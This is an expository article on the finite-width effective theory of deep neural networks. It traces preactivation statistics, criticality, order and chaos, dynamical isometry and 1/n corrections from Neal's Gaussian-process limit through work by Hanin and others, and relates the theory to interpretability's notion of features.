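# The finite-width effective theory of deep networks: how preactivation statistics flow from layer to layer, and what this says about learned features

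## What the theory describes: random networks, layers and features

A neural network is a function built from many simple units arranged in layers. A computer adjusts the network's numerical settings until its outputs fit a set of examples. The finite-width effective theory of deep networks describes such functions mathematically, starting from an idealized network with infinitely many units in each layer, where the statistics follow the Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. It then adds corrections in powers of 1/n, where n is the number of units per layer in a real network. Roberts and Yaida (2021) gave the fullest statement of the theory in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, drawing on research with the mathematician Boris Hanin. In physics, an effective theory describes a large system using only the few quantities that matter at the scale of interest, as thermodynamics describes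 steam without following its molecules.

Before a network learns to tell photographs of cats from other photographs, its parameters are random numbers. For networks in that state, the theory gives good predictions of how large the signals in the tenth layer will typically be and how much that size will vary from one random start to another. Someone who wants to understand the trained network needs to know whether anything in the tenth layer responds to whiskers, and whether the network uses it. It isn't obvious that the statistics of random networks help answer those questions.

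*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) raises the concern that one field-theory treatment of networks describes the internals in fine detail at random initialization but leaves out the network's output and the effect of training. Roberts and Yaida's stated goal, by contrast, is to describe the distribution of trained networks, and they approach it by expanding the trained function around its random starting point. The random network therefore matters even to a reader who cares only about the trained one.

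### The network and its random start

Each unit, or neuron, does two things. It adds up the signals that reach it, each multiplied by a weight, together with a constant, the bias. The total is the neuron's preactivation, z. The neuron then applies a fixed function s, the activation function, and sends the result on. In a fully connected network, where every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next, the rule is

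z_i^(ℓ+1) = b_i^(ℓ+1) + Σ_j W_ij^(ℓ+1) s(z_j^(ℓ))

Here ℓ counts the layers, j runs over the neurons of layer ℓ, and W_ij is the weight that neuron i applies to the signal from neuron j. The first layer takes the raw input (such as the brightness of each pixel) in place of s(z_j), and the preactivations of the last layer are the network's output. Common choices for s are tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, and the ReLU, which returns z when z is positive and zero otherwise. The function s has to be nonlinear because with s(z) = z, the network would reduce to a single linear map plus a constant, however many layers it had.

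The layers between input and output are the hidden layers. The width n is the number of neurons in a hidden layer, and the depth L is the number of layers. Roberts and Yaida draw a toy network with four inputs, three hidden layers of five neurons and one output, which has 91 weights and biases. This number grows with the square of the width and in proportion to the depth.

Training adjusts all these numbers, which together form a long vector θ. A loss function measures how badly the outputs miss their targets on the training examples, and gradient descent repeats one small correction many times:

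θ_new = θ_old − η ∇loss(θ_old)

The gradient ∇loss points in the direction that increases the loss fastest, so each step goes in the opposite direction. The learning rate η sets the size of the step.

Training starts from random weights and biases. If they all started at zero, every neuron in a hidden layer would compute the same thing and receive the same updates, so a layer of a thousand neurons would act like a layer of one. In the theory, each bias is drawn from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance C_b, and each weight from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance C_W/n, where n is the number of neurons feeding in. A sum of n independent terms has n times the variance of one term, so without the division by n the signals would grow with the width. With it, C_W and C_b can be ordinary-sized numbers. In a deep network, most choices of C_W and C_b make signals grow or fade exponentially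 from layer to layer. "Criticality" refers to the special values that avoid this.

### What an ensemble average says about one network

The ensemble is the set of all networks that repeated random draws of the weights would produce. Averages in the theory are over this set, with the input held fixed. Suppose we show one photograph to a million freshly initialized networks and record the preactivation of neuron 17 in the tenth layer of each. The average is zero, because every weight is as likely to be negative as positive. But we can't use this average to determine the neuron's value in a particular network, which might be 0.8 or −1.3, or whether that neuron will respond strongly to whiskers after training.

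Symmetry makes this worse, because swapping neurons 17 and 18 in the same layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the function the network computes. The swapped network is as probable as the original, so no average over the ensemble can distinguish neuron 17 from the others in its layer.

Other ensemble averages do carry over to single networks. One example is the average squared preactivation across the neurons of the first hidden layer. It typically differs from its ensemble mean by about 14 percent with 100 neurons and about 1.4 percent with 10,000. The scatter is larger in deeper layers because fluctuations pass from each layer to the next. The theory is therefore informative about a particular network when a quantity averages over many neurons, and much less so when it concerns a single neuron.

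Whether training preserves the differences between draws is an empirical question. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, review evidence that networks trained from different random starts often arrive at similar internal representations, and that the similarity grows with model size and performance. If so, part of what a trained network represents comes from the data and hardly depends on the draw, which would help any statistical theory. They add that the apparent convergence depends heavily on the measure of similarity used, and that its full extent is not yet known.

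### Why wide layers are nearly Gaussian

By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent random terms has a nearly Gaussian distribution if no term dominates, almost regardless of how each term is distributed. A preactivation is a sum over all the neurons of the previous layer. Roberts and Yaida work out the consequences layer by layer.

In the first layer, the input is fixed and the weights are Gaussian. A weighted sum of independent Gaussian numbers is Gaussian, so the preactivations are exactly Gaussian at any width.

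In the second layer the incoming signals s(z_j) are random too. Suppose for a moment that the first layer is frozen. Then each second-layer preactivation is again exactly Gaussian, with variance

Ĝ = C_b + C_W (1/n) Σ_j s(z_j)²

But Ĝ depends on the draw of the first layer. Across the ensemble, then, the preactivation follows a mixture of bell curves, some narrow and some broad, and such a mixture has a sharper peak and heavier tails than any single bell curve. How far it departs from a Gaussian depends on how much Ĝ varies. Since Ĝ contains an average over n independent neurons, its variance is V/n, where

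V = C_W² ( ⟨s(z)⁴⟩ − ⟨s(z)²⟩² )

and the angle brackets stand for an average over the Gaussian first-layer preactivation. Roberts and Yaida call V the four-point vertex, because it governs the average of a product of four preactivations. As the width grows V stays the same size and V/n shrinks to zero. Ĝ then settles at a fixed value, the kernel K, and the mixture collapses into one Gaussian with variance K.

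Excess kurtosis, the usual measure of heavy tails, is zero for a Gaussian. For a second-layer preactivation in a ReLU network with C_b = 0 and C_W = 2, it is 15/n. That is 1.5 at width 10, a large departure from Gaussian, and 0.015 at width 1,000, which would be hard to notice without a large sample.

All the neurons in the second layer share the same Ĝ, so in a draw where Ĝ is large, they all tend to have large preactivations, of either sign. The sizes of their preactivations are therefore correlated even though the values are not, and this dependence disappears only at infinite width. Physicists call such a dependence an interaction. *Criticality in Neural Network Function Space through Wilsonian Fixed Points* (2026) treats the infinitely wide network as a free theory, meaning one without interactions, and the finite network as an interacting theory worth studying in its own right.

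Mathematicians have since bounded the error of the Gaussian approximation. In *Quantitative CLTs in Deep Neural Networks*, Favaro, Hanin and colleagues (2023) proved that the distance between a random network of fixed depth and its Gaussian limit shrinks as a power of the width, with an exponent that depends on how distance is measured. *Universality in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives explicit bounds for non-Gaussian weight distributions.

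The argument does need the weights to be independent, and training destroys that independence because every gradient step updates all the weights using the same examples. The derivation above therefore holds only at initialization, and describing the network after that takes a separate calculation.

### The renormalization group in one example

The theory calculates each layer's distribution by averaging over the possible preactivations of the layer before it. Physicists do this kind of repeated averaging with the renormalization group, a method that tracks how the description of a system changes as one removes fine detail. *Real Space Renormalization Group for One-Dimensional Ising Chains* (Singh and Singh, 2024) works through the simplest example, a row of tiny magnets called the one-dimensional Ising chain.

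Each magnet, or spin, S points up (+1) or down (−1) and feels only its two neighbors. A single number, the coupling J, measures how strongly neighbors tend to align, relative to the temperature. The probability of an arrangement is proportional to exp(J Σ S_i S_{i+1}). Now remove every second spin by summing over its two possible values. For the spin S₂ that sits between S₁ and S₃, the sum is

exp(J(S₁ + S₃)) + exp(−J(S₁ + S₃))

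This equals 2 cosh(2J) when S₁ and S₃ agree and 2 when they disagree. The surviving spins thus still favor agreement, and they form another Ising chain with half as many members and a new coupling J′. Matching the two cases gives

J′ = ½ ln cosh(2J), or equivalently tanh J′ = (tanh J)²

When the coupling J starts at 1, repeating the step reduces it to 0.66, 0.35, 0.11 and then 0.01, and this movement is called the flow. The chain has two fixed points, values that the step leaves unchanged: zero, where the spins are independent, and infinity, where they align perfectly. Every finite starting value flows to zero, so the spins look independent at large enough distances.

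Near a fixed point, each step multiplies any small deviation by a constant factor. For the one-dimensional chain, this factor is tanh(2J) evaluated at the fixed point, which is 0 at one fixed point and 1 at the other. A phase transition, such as the sudden loss of magnetism in heated iron, requires a factor greater than 1, so the chain has none.

*From Qubit to Qubit* (2026), a textbook, explains that the two-dimensional case is harder because removing spins from a square lattice creates new couplings between more distant spins, among groups of four, and so on without end. In 1966 Leo Kadanoff proposed replacing each block of spins with a single spin pointing in the majority direction. According to this argument, near the critical temperature the extra couplings shrink away as the blocking is repeated, and only two quantities, related to temperature and magnetic field, still matter. Systems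 that differ in their details can then flow to the same fixed point and behave alike at large scales, which physicists call universality.

Roberts and Yaida treat each layer of a network as one step of this kind. They sum over the possible preactivations of layer ℓ to get the distribution for layer ℓ+1, and compute the new kernel and four-point vertex from the old ones, much as J′ is computed from J. The recursion doesn't depend on how closely layers resemble physical scales, which is a separate question.

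### Two meanings of "feature"

Roberts and Yaida call every neuron, hidden or not, a feature, meaning a number that depends on the input. The neurons of one layer together make up a representation. The number doesn't have to mean anything. Neuron 17 in the first layer of an untrained cat classifier is a feature, though it only computes a random weighted sum of pixels. Feature learning is then a change during training in how these numbers depend on the input. Simon and colleagues report that its exact definition is still disputed, but that everyone agrees the hidden activations for a given input must at least move away from their initial values.

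Researchers in interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute internally, require more of a feature. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a feature as any representation in the model that corresponds to a human-interpretable concept, and says that strengthening or suppressing it should change the related behavior. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a "Golden Gate Bridge" direction, along which a layer's activation vector has a large component when the input concerns the bridge. Usage varies within interpretability too. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) reports that "feature" is applied to single neurons, directions, entries of a learned dictionary of directions, and nodes of a circuit.

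*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) compares neurons with meaningful directions in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. The directions come from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that learn to rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. For a random set of these directions, the best-matching neurons had almost no resemblance to them in content. Someone who knew the statistics of every neuron in that model would therefore still need a separate method to find the directions.

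The theory is relevant to interpretability in one respect. It can be used to try to calculate how much a hidden layer's activations change during training, and they must change for the layer to acquire a direction for whiskers through training. A layer that never moves from its random start may still contain usable directions, but training cannot have put them there. Roberts and Yaida mention a suggestion that untrained networks already include crude edge detectors. Many different sets of directions are compatible with the same size of change, so the calculation could be accurate and still leave open whether a direction for whiskers is among them.

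## Infinitely wide networks and the search for stable signals, 1994 to 2018

In 1994 Radford Neal showed that a random network with one hidden layer becomes a Gaussian process as the layer grows infinitely wide. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the function's values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. If the mean is zero, the covariance K(x, x′) between the values at each pair of inputs completely specifies the process. Neal proved that the limit exists, and Williams, in *Computing with infinite networks*, derived explicit covariance functions for particular activation functions and weight distributions, which made it possible to calculate with the limit.

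Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, extended the result to deep networks by applying the central limit theorem once per layer, letting the layers become infinitely wide one after another. In a real network, all the layers are finite at once, and each is only approximately Gaussian. Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018), in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, pointed out that the rate at which one layer approaches its limit could, in principle, alter the limit of the next. They proved that the network still converges to a Gaussian process when all the hidden layers grow together, even at different rates, for any fixed number of layers. Their proof requires the activation function to grow at most linearly, |s(z)| ≤ c + m|z|, so that a rare large preactivation can't produce an enormous output. Tanh and ReLU satisfy this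 condition, but an exponential activation function doesn't. Other researchers found the same limit in convolutional networks, according to the short history in *Scaling Limits of Wide Neural Networks with Weight Sharing* (2019).

### Predictions from a fixed kernel

A Gaussian process can make predictions without gradient descent. In effect, one keeps the random functions that roughly agree with the training targets and averages them. The average at a new input x has the form

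f(x) = Σ_i a_i K(x, x_i)

where the x_i are the training inputs and the coefficients a_i solve a set of linear equations involving the targets. The labels "cat" and "not cat" affect only the coefficients. The kernel K depends on the depth, the activation function, C_W and C_b, and stays the same whatever the labels are. If K treats two photographs of cats as unrelated, training can't make them similar. The infinitely wide network in this limit therefore has no feature learning at all.

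The Gaussian process still predicted surprisingly well. Lee and colleagues compared it with trained fully connected networks on two standard sets of small images, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the color photographs of CIFAR-10. With 45,000 training photographs, their best ReLU Gaussian process classified 55.7 percent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, against 53.1 percent for the best trained ReLU network. On MNIST the figures were 98.8 and 98.6 percent. As the trained networks became wider, their accuracy approached that of the Gaussian process. Lee and colleagues concluded that flexible representation learning had brought no clear advantage in these experiments. That conclusion may not generalize, since convolutional networks score well above 90 percent on CIFAR-10, and a fully connected network at 53 percent may have learned few useful features. Matthews and colleagues also found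 close agreement between finite Bayesian networks and Gaussian processes on five of six small datasets, but they regarded the limit's lack of a hierarchical representation as a possible reason to avoid it.

### The kernel recursion

In a finite layer, the variance Ĝ depends on the average of s(z_j)² over the previous layer's neurons. At infinite width that average becomes the expected value E[s(z)²] for a single Gaussian neuron, so the kernel for one input follows the recursion

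K^(ℓ+1) = C_b + C_W E[s(z)²], with z Gaussian of variance K^(ℓ)

For two inputs x and x′, a product takes the place of the square:

K^(ℓ+1)(x, x′) = C_b + C_W E[s(z) s(z′)]

where z and z′ are jointly Gaussian, with the variances and covariance of layer ℓ. Two variances and one covariance therefore determine the same three numbers in the next layer, and repeating the calculation takes one through a network of any depth.

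The ReLU makes the average easy. It sets half of a symmetric distribution to zero and leaves the other half alone, so E[s(z)²] = K/2 and

K^(ℓ+1) = C_b + (C_W/2) K^(ℓ)

With C_b = 0, each layer multiplies the variance by C_W/2. At C_W = 2 the variance stays constant. At C_W = 1.8, fifty layers multiply it by 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, and at C_W = 2.2 they multiply it by about 117. A ten percent error in C_W that looks harmless in a shallow network is enough to make a deep one fail.

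He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, derived the value C_W = 2 from this factor of one half. The older "Xavier" initialization assumes a linear activation function and amounts to C_W = 1. In a ReLU network, this halves the variance at every layer and shrinks it about a billionfold over thirty layers. In their experiments, a 30-layer convolutional network learned with C_W = 2 but stalled completely with Xavier initialization. A 22-layer network learned with either, though sooner with C_W = 2. The final error rates of a 14-layer network were almost the same (33.8 and 33.9 percent), so in these tests initialization affected whether and how fast a network learned more than its final accuracy.

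### Signal size and the difference between inputs

A network can keep a stable variance and still lose the differences between its inputs. Take a ReLU network with C_W = 1.8 again, but give the biases a variance of 0.1. An input that starts with K = 1 now keeps K = 1 at every layer, because 0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1. The biases replace the variance that the weights lose. But the biases are the same for every input, so they can't restore the difference between two photographs. For similar photographs, the squared difference between their preactivations still shrinks by a factor of 0.9 per layer. After fifty layers, about 0.5 percent of it is left, even though the variance for each photograph is stable.

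This is why the theory uses two susceptibilities. The parallel susceptibility describes how a small change in the kernel of a single input carries over to the next layer:

χ_∥ = dK^(ℓ+1)/dK^(ℓ) = C_W E[s′(z)² + s(z) s″(z)]

The perpendicular susceptibility describes a small difference between two inputs of equal size. When one subtracts their preactivations, the biases cancel, and s(z) − s(z′) is approximately s′(z)(z − z′). The average squared difference in the next layer is therefore the old one multiplied by

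χ_⊥ = C_W E[s′(z)²]

Roberts and Yaida explain that the parallel and perpendicular susceptibilities get their names from geometry. Making an input brighter overall moves its vector parallel to itself, while changing the input without changing the vector's length moves it perpendicular to itself. Their definition of criticality requires both susceptibilities to equal one.

For a ReLU network, χ_∥ and χ_⊥ both equal C_W/2 whatever the kernel, so both equal one when C_W = 2. For tanh, s and s″ have opposite signs, which makes χ_∥ smaller than χ_⊥ unless K is zero. Both can therefore equal one only at C_W = 1 and C_b = 0, where the fixed point is K = 0. Differences of this kind later led Roberts and Yaida to sort activation functions into universality classes. The papers of 2016 to 2018 mostly used a looser definition and called a network critical whenever χ_⊥ = 1, which for tanh holds along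 a line of values of C_W and C_b.

Even at criticality, the susceptibilities describe only small differences between inputs. If the preactivations of two inputs have zero correlation in the first layer of a critical ReLU network, the two-input recursion gives a correlation of 0.87 after ten more layers and about 0.99 after fifty. Inputs still become more alike with depth, but the gap between their correlation and one shrinks as a power of the depth instead of exponentially.

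*Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks* (2026) uses the two susceptibilities to study networks that mix tanh with Swish, a smooth relative of the ReLU. Signals contract when tanh dominates and expand when Swish does. At a mixing parameter of about 0.83, both measured susceptibilities are close to one at every layer.

### Order, chaos and trainable depth

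Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016) introduced the picture of two phases in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*. They studied tanh networks, whose kernel for a single input settles at a fixed point K*, often within about four layers. They then followed how the correlation c between two inputs changes from layer to layer. A correlation of one is always a fixed point, since identical inputs give identical preactivations, and χ_⊥ determines whether it is stable.

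When χ_⊥ is below one, the network is in the ordered phase. The shared biases dominate and the correlation between any two inputs approaches one, so photographs of a cat and a truck produce almost the same preactivations in the deep layers. When χ_⊥ is above one, the network is in the chaotic phase, and the correlation between nearby inputs falls to a fixed value below one. Two photographs of the same cat that differ in a few pixels end up as different as any other pair. In simulations with 1,000 neurons per layer, correlations took about twenty layers to settle.

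Poole and colleagues showed that deep random networks in the chaotic phase can compute complicated functions. When they fed a circle of inputs into such networks, the circle became a tangled curve whose total curvature grew exponentially with depth. They proved that no shallow network can compute such functions efficiently. But a network that can represent complicated functions may still be impossible to train.

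Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, turned the phases into a prediction about training. Close to its fixed point, the correlation's remaining distance from it shrinks in proportion to exp(−ℓ/ξ), where ξ is a depth scale measured in layers. In the ordered phase

ξ = −1/ln χ_⊥

so χ_⊥ = 0.9 gives a depth scale of 9.5 layers and χ_⊥ = 0.99 gives about 100. The scale becomes infinite at the boundary between order and chaos, and it is finite again on the chaotic side. They also found that χ_⊥ governs the gradients. The squared gradient changes by a factor of χ_⊥ for each layer it passes on its way back from the output, so gradients vanish in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic one. The derivation treats the weights of the backward pass as independent of those of the forward pass, which isn't true, yet measurements in random networks of 240 layers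 agreed well with it.

Schoenholz and colleagues then trained fully connected tanh networks of 10 to 300 layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with C_W between 1 and 4 and C_b fixed at 0.05. Networks could learn when their depth was below about 6ξ. At 6ξ, roughly 0.25 percent of the initial deviation is left. The limit held for both datasets, different training times and two optimizers. The number six came from the experiments, and the researchers had no explanation for it.

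Since χ_⊥ controls both gradients and correlations, vanishing gradients alone could explain these results. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training, separates the two effects. It makes even identical inputs look different to the deeper layers, so ξ stays finite for all C_W and C_b, but the size of the gradients can still remain stable. When Schoenholz and colleagues dropped one percent of the neurons, the maximum trainable depth fell to about 100 layers, and ξ predicted the trainable region well. Lee and colleagues found supporting evidence in Gaussian processes, which have no gradients that could vanish. Their accuracy was highest near the critical line and fell toward chance away from it, more quickly for deeper kernels, because the kernel becomes almost the same for all pairs of inputs, until the computer's arithmetic can't represent the remaining differences.

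*The Nonlinearity Coefficient* (2021) criticizes this line of work for never defining "signal propagation" and for treating correlation as a measure of information. The criticism is fair as a point about terminology. Adding a constant to every input raises their correlations without destroying information, and a layer with highly correlated outputs may still hold everything needed to distinguish a cat from a truck. The experiments support the narrower claim that ordinary training fails when a network starts with such highly correlated outputs. *Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains* (2025) reports a consistent result on MNIST, where networks with 300 layers of 300 neurons trained successfully in roughly the region where signal strength is most sensitive to the weight variance, which lies around the transition.

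### Dynamical isometry

Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017), in *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, studied the Jacobian, the matrix that converts a small change in the network's input into the change in its output. Its singular values are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks changes along a set of perpendicular directions. Their mean square is χ_⊥ᴸ in a network of L layers, so it equals one at criticality, where χ_⊥ = 1. Even then, the Jacobian can stretch changes enormously along a few directions and shrink them almost to zero along many others. Dynamical isometry is the stronger condition that *all* the singular values are close to one.

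For a critical ReLU network with Gaussian weights and depth L, Pennington and colleagues calculated that the largest squared singular value is approximately 2eL. At 200 layers, the network therefore stretches some direction by a factor of about 33, while the mean squared singular value is still one. Replacing the Gaussian weight matrices with random orthogonal ones, which preserve the length of every vector, lowers the factor only to about 23, because the ReLU discards half of the signals.

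Orthogonal weights do much better with a function like tanh, which is nearly linear around zero. If K* is small, most preactivations fall in the linear range and the layer behaves almost like a rotation. Pennington and colleagues worked this out for "hard tanh", which is exactly linear between −1 and 1 and flat outside. To achieve isometry over L layers, the fraction of neurons on the flat part has to be about 1/L or less, which is one neuron in 200 for a 200-layer network. But the network then starts out computing a nearly linear function, so training has to supply nearly all of the nonlinearity that a useful feature needs.

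Pennington and colleagues trained networks with 200 layers of 400 neurons on CIFAR-10, all critical (χ_⊥ = 1). Orthogonal tanh networks with C_W = 1.05 learned several orders of magnitude faster than ReLU networks, and the ranking was the same for four optimizers. For tanh networks with C_W = 2, where K* is larger, orthogonal weights made little difference, as the theory predicted. Learning speed and test accuracy both peaked when networks started with a small but nonzero K*, rather than with perfect isometry. This starting point also preserved isometry best during training.

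### Ten thousand layers

Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*, extended the theory to convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter of weights at every position in an image. They found the same critical line as for fully connected networks. But a convolutional layer also has to preserve the differences between positions in an image. They found that if the initial weight variance is spread evenly over the filter, each layer averages over neighboring positions, and spatial detail fades with depth even at criticality, starting with the finest detail.

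Their remedy was to initialize the center of the filter with a random orthogonal matrix and set all other weights to zero. Each position then passes its signal to the same position in the next layer, and the filter acquires its spatial pattern only through training. With this "Delta-Orthogonal" initialization and tanh, they trained networks of 10,000 layers without normalization or residual connections. Test accuracy reached 99 percent on MNIST and 82 percent on CIFAR-10. In a separate comparison of 4,000-layer networks on MNIST, accuracy with critical Gaussian weights was still below 60 percent after 90,000 training steps, while accuracy with orthogonal weights reached 95 percent after 10,000.

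Xiao and colleagues could train a 10,000-layer network, but test accuracy in their experiments stopped improving somewhere in the tens or hundreds of layers. Getting a signal through more layers than that evidently doesn't cause them to learn anything more useful. A 50-layer network of the same kind reached 89.9 percent on CIFAR-10 when they left out an early step that reduced the image's resolution to save computation. They suggested that residual connections and normalization must do more than make training easier, and probably also define a better class of models.

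### Normalization and residual connections

Most practitioners never had to look for the critical line, because those two design changes removed much of the need. A residual (or skip) connection adds a block's input to its output, so the block only has to compute a correction. A normalization layer rescales signals to a standard size. Batch normalization does this for each neuron, using its mean and variance over the group of training examples the network is processing together.

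Yang and Schoenholz (2017), in *Mean Field Residual Networks*, showed that with residual connections and tanh, correlations approach their fixed point as a power of the depth instead of exponentially, so the network stays near the boundary between order and chaos for many layers without precise tuning. The best initial variances still depended on depth, so no fixed rule such as C_W = 2 can be optimal for every depth. Their networks were fully connected and had no normalization.

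Batch normalization without residual connections behaves worse. It rescales every signal, so the preactivations no longer depend on C_W or C_b. But Yang, Pennington and colleagues (2019) proved in *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* that the gradients in such a network grow exponentially with depth, whatever the initial variances or activation function. A more nearly linear activation function reduces the growth. They also observed that the gradients of different layers became much more similar in size after a single training step, which was enough for shallower networks to train adequately.

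De and Smith (2020), in *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks*, explained why the combination works. In a ReLU network with C_W = 2 and residual connections but no normalization, each block adds as much variance as it receives, so the variance doubles with each block and grows as 2^ℓ. If each block normalizes its input first, it adds a variance of about one however large that input is. The total variance then grows in proportion to ℓ, and block ℓ contributes a fraction of about 1/(ℓ+1). Most blocks in a deep network therefore start close to the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has both susceptibilities equal to one.

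If this explanation is right, networks should train without normalization as long as the blocks' contributions are small. De and Smith tested this on CIFAR-10 by multiplying each block's contribution by a trainable number that started at 1/√d in a network of d blocks. At 1,000 layers the test accuracy was 94.2 percent, against 94.6 percent with batch normalization. When the number started at 1, training already failed at 100 layers. They also divided the output of every block by √2 in a separate test, which keeps the variance constant but leaves the block far from the identity. That network reached 88.9 percent at 100 layers and couldn't be trained at 1,000, so a stable signal size was again not enough.

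By 2020, according to De and Smith, almost all state-of-the-art networks contained both residual connections and normalization. Engineers who use both don't have to choose C_W very carefully, but they now have to pay attention to the scale of the blocks' contributions. The kernel calculations still have practical uses. *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers* (2021) describes a method that adjusts the activation functions and initial weights until the network's initial kernel has a suitable shape. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, residual networks prepared this way trained without normalization about as fast as standard ones, but generalized slightly worse. With an optimizer called K-FAC, the method gave similar results for networks with neither normalization nor residual connections.

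## First corrections for finite width, 2018 to 2020

In the infinite-width limit, Ĝ no longer varies between random draws, so neurons in the same layer are independent. *Para-Gaussian Approximations of Random Deep Neural Networks* (Nica and Ortmann, 2026) shows that the covariance of two neurons' squared preactivations equals the variance of Ĝ.

The variation in one wide layer is small. Between 2018 and 2020, several researchers calculated how it builds up over many layers, first for linear and ReLU networks and then for networks with nearly any activation function.

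### A deep linear network, solved exactly

A network with the linear activation s(z) = z would be poor at classifying images of cats, but its signals still pass through many layers of random weights, and one can calculate their fluctuations exactly.

Set C_W = 1 and C_b = 0, and let q be the mean squared activation of a layer with n neurons. If we hold that layer fixed, the preactivations in the next layer are independent Gaussians with variance q. The next layer's mean square is therefore

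q_next = q × (g₁² + … + g_n²)/n

where the g's are independent Gaussians with variance one. Their sum of squares follows the chi-squared distribution with n degrees of freedom. After division by n it has mean 1 and variance 2/n, so its average square is 1 + 2/n. Each layer has new weights, so the factors from different layers are independent and their averages multiply. After L layers,

E[q²] / E[q]² = (1 + 2/n)^L

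This ratio would be 1 if the signal had the same size in every draw. At n = 100 it is 1.22 after 10 layers and 7.24 after 100. The first-order estimate, 1 + 2L/n, gives 1.20 and 3, which is close at 10 layers but less than half the actual ratio at 100.

The reason is that (1 + 2/n)^L is close to exp(2L/n), which expands to

1 + 2(L/n) + 2(L/n)² + (4/3)(L/n)³ + …

Each further term in the expansion has another power of L/n. When the depth is comparable to the width, the later terms are as large as the first, however wide the network is. A network with 1,000 layers of 1,000 neurons has a ratio of 7.37, slightly more than the network with 100 layers of 100, although 1/n is ten times smaller. The expansion is therefore accurate when L/n is small, but a small 1/n alone isn't enough.

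A typical draw also differs from the average. Hanin and Nica (2018) proved in *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks* that the logarithm of the signal's growth is approximately Gaussian, with mean −β/2 and variance β, where β = 2L/n for the linear network. With 100 layers of 100 neurons, the median signal shrinks to 37 percent of its original size. About three draws in four shrink the signal, and a few very large ones keep the average growth factor at one.

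For the same reason, the order of the infinite-width and infinite-depth limits matters. The signal keeps its size at any depth if the width goes to infinity first, but it dies out in almost every draw of the weights if the depth grows while the width stays fixed.

### ReLU networks and narrow layers

For a critical ReLU network, with C_W = 2, the same calculation uses 2 max(0, z)² in place of z². For a Gaussian z with variance one, this quantity has mean 1 and mean square 6, so its variance is 5 and the ratio becomes (1 + 5/n)^L. At n = 100, the ratio is 1.63 after 10 layers and about 131 after 100. The first-order estimates are 1.5 and 6.

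The fluctuations are larger because about half the neurons are switched off, so the average depends on fewer of them. Hanin and Nica give one formula for both cases. If each neuron passes on its signal with probability p, the coefficient is 3/p − 1, which is 2 when every neuron is on and 5 when half of them are.

In a ReLU network without biases, changing C_W multiplies the signal by the same factor in every draw, so the ratio stays the same. Only changing the architecture can reduce the ratio. When the layers have different widths, the sum 1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + … replaces L/n. Narrow layers contribute the most to this sum, and one layer of 10 neurons adds as much as ten layers of 100. For a fixed depth and total number of neurons, the sum is smallest when all layers are equally wide.

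Hanin and Rolnick (2018), in *How to Start Training*, tested whether this sum of reciprocal widths matters in training. They trained fully connected ReLU networks on MNIST and counted the passes through the data needed to reach 20 percent accuracy, twice the rate of random guessing. Some networks had layers of 30 and 10 neurons, either alternating or with all the wide layers at one end. Others had a constant width of 15 or 20. Because 1/30 + 1/10 = 2/15, the mixed networks had the same sum as width-15 networks of the same depth, and they needed about the same number of passes. The width-20 networks had as many neurons as the mixed ones but a smaller sum, and they needed fewer passes at every depth.

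Hanin and Rolnick concluded that width should grow roughly in proportion to depth. They suspected that if signal sizes vary too much between layers, some weights barely move from their random starting values while others receive updates so large that they become random again. The experiment covered only the very start of training, so it doesn't show whether the slower networks would have ended up less accurate.

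Their analysis gives another reason why residual connections help. If the residual blocks' contributions are small enough to keep the average signal size stable, the fluctuations also remain bounded, so a deep residual network can be fairly narrow.

### Gradients that are stable only on average

Gradients show the same pattern. *Which Neural Net Architectures Give Rise to Exploding and Vanishing Gradients?* (Hanin, 2018) studies the derivative of one output with respect to one input in a critical ReLU network. The average of the squared derivative is 1/n₀, where n₀ is the number of inputs, regardless of the depth and the hidden widths, so by this measure gradients neither explode nor vanish. But the average of the derivative's fourth power grows exponentially with the sum of the reciprocals of the hidden-layer widths.

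If gradients are much larger for some draws of the initial weights than for others, nobody can choose a suitable learning rate before drawing the weights. A single learning rate also can't suit every weight in a network whose derivatives differ by orders of magnitude. Hanin proved that a family of increasingly deep ReLU networks avoids both problems exactly when the sum of the reciprocals of the hidden-layer widths stays bounded.

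Hanin and Nica then found the approximate distribution. The weights are distributed symmetrically around zero, so each ReLU neuron is equally likely to be on or off. They showed that the network stretches a small change in its input just as a product of random matrices does when each row is set to zero with probability one half. The logarithm of the squared stretch is again approximately Gaussian with mean −β/2 and variance β, now with β = 5L/n. With 100 layers of 100 neurons, the median squared stretch is 8 percent of the average, and about two thirds of random draws of the weights give a value between 1 and 77 percent of the average. With 1,000 neurons per layer, that range is 38 to 158 percent. The theorem covers many weight distributions besides the Gaussian, and their exact shape affects β only through a small term from the first layer.

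Roberts and Yaida later argued that criticality is enough to prevent both signals and gradients from exploding or vanishing. In a ReLU network whose depth is close to its width, this holds on average over random initializations but not for a typical one.

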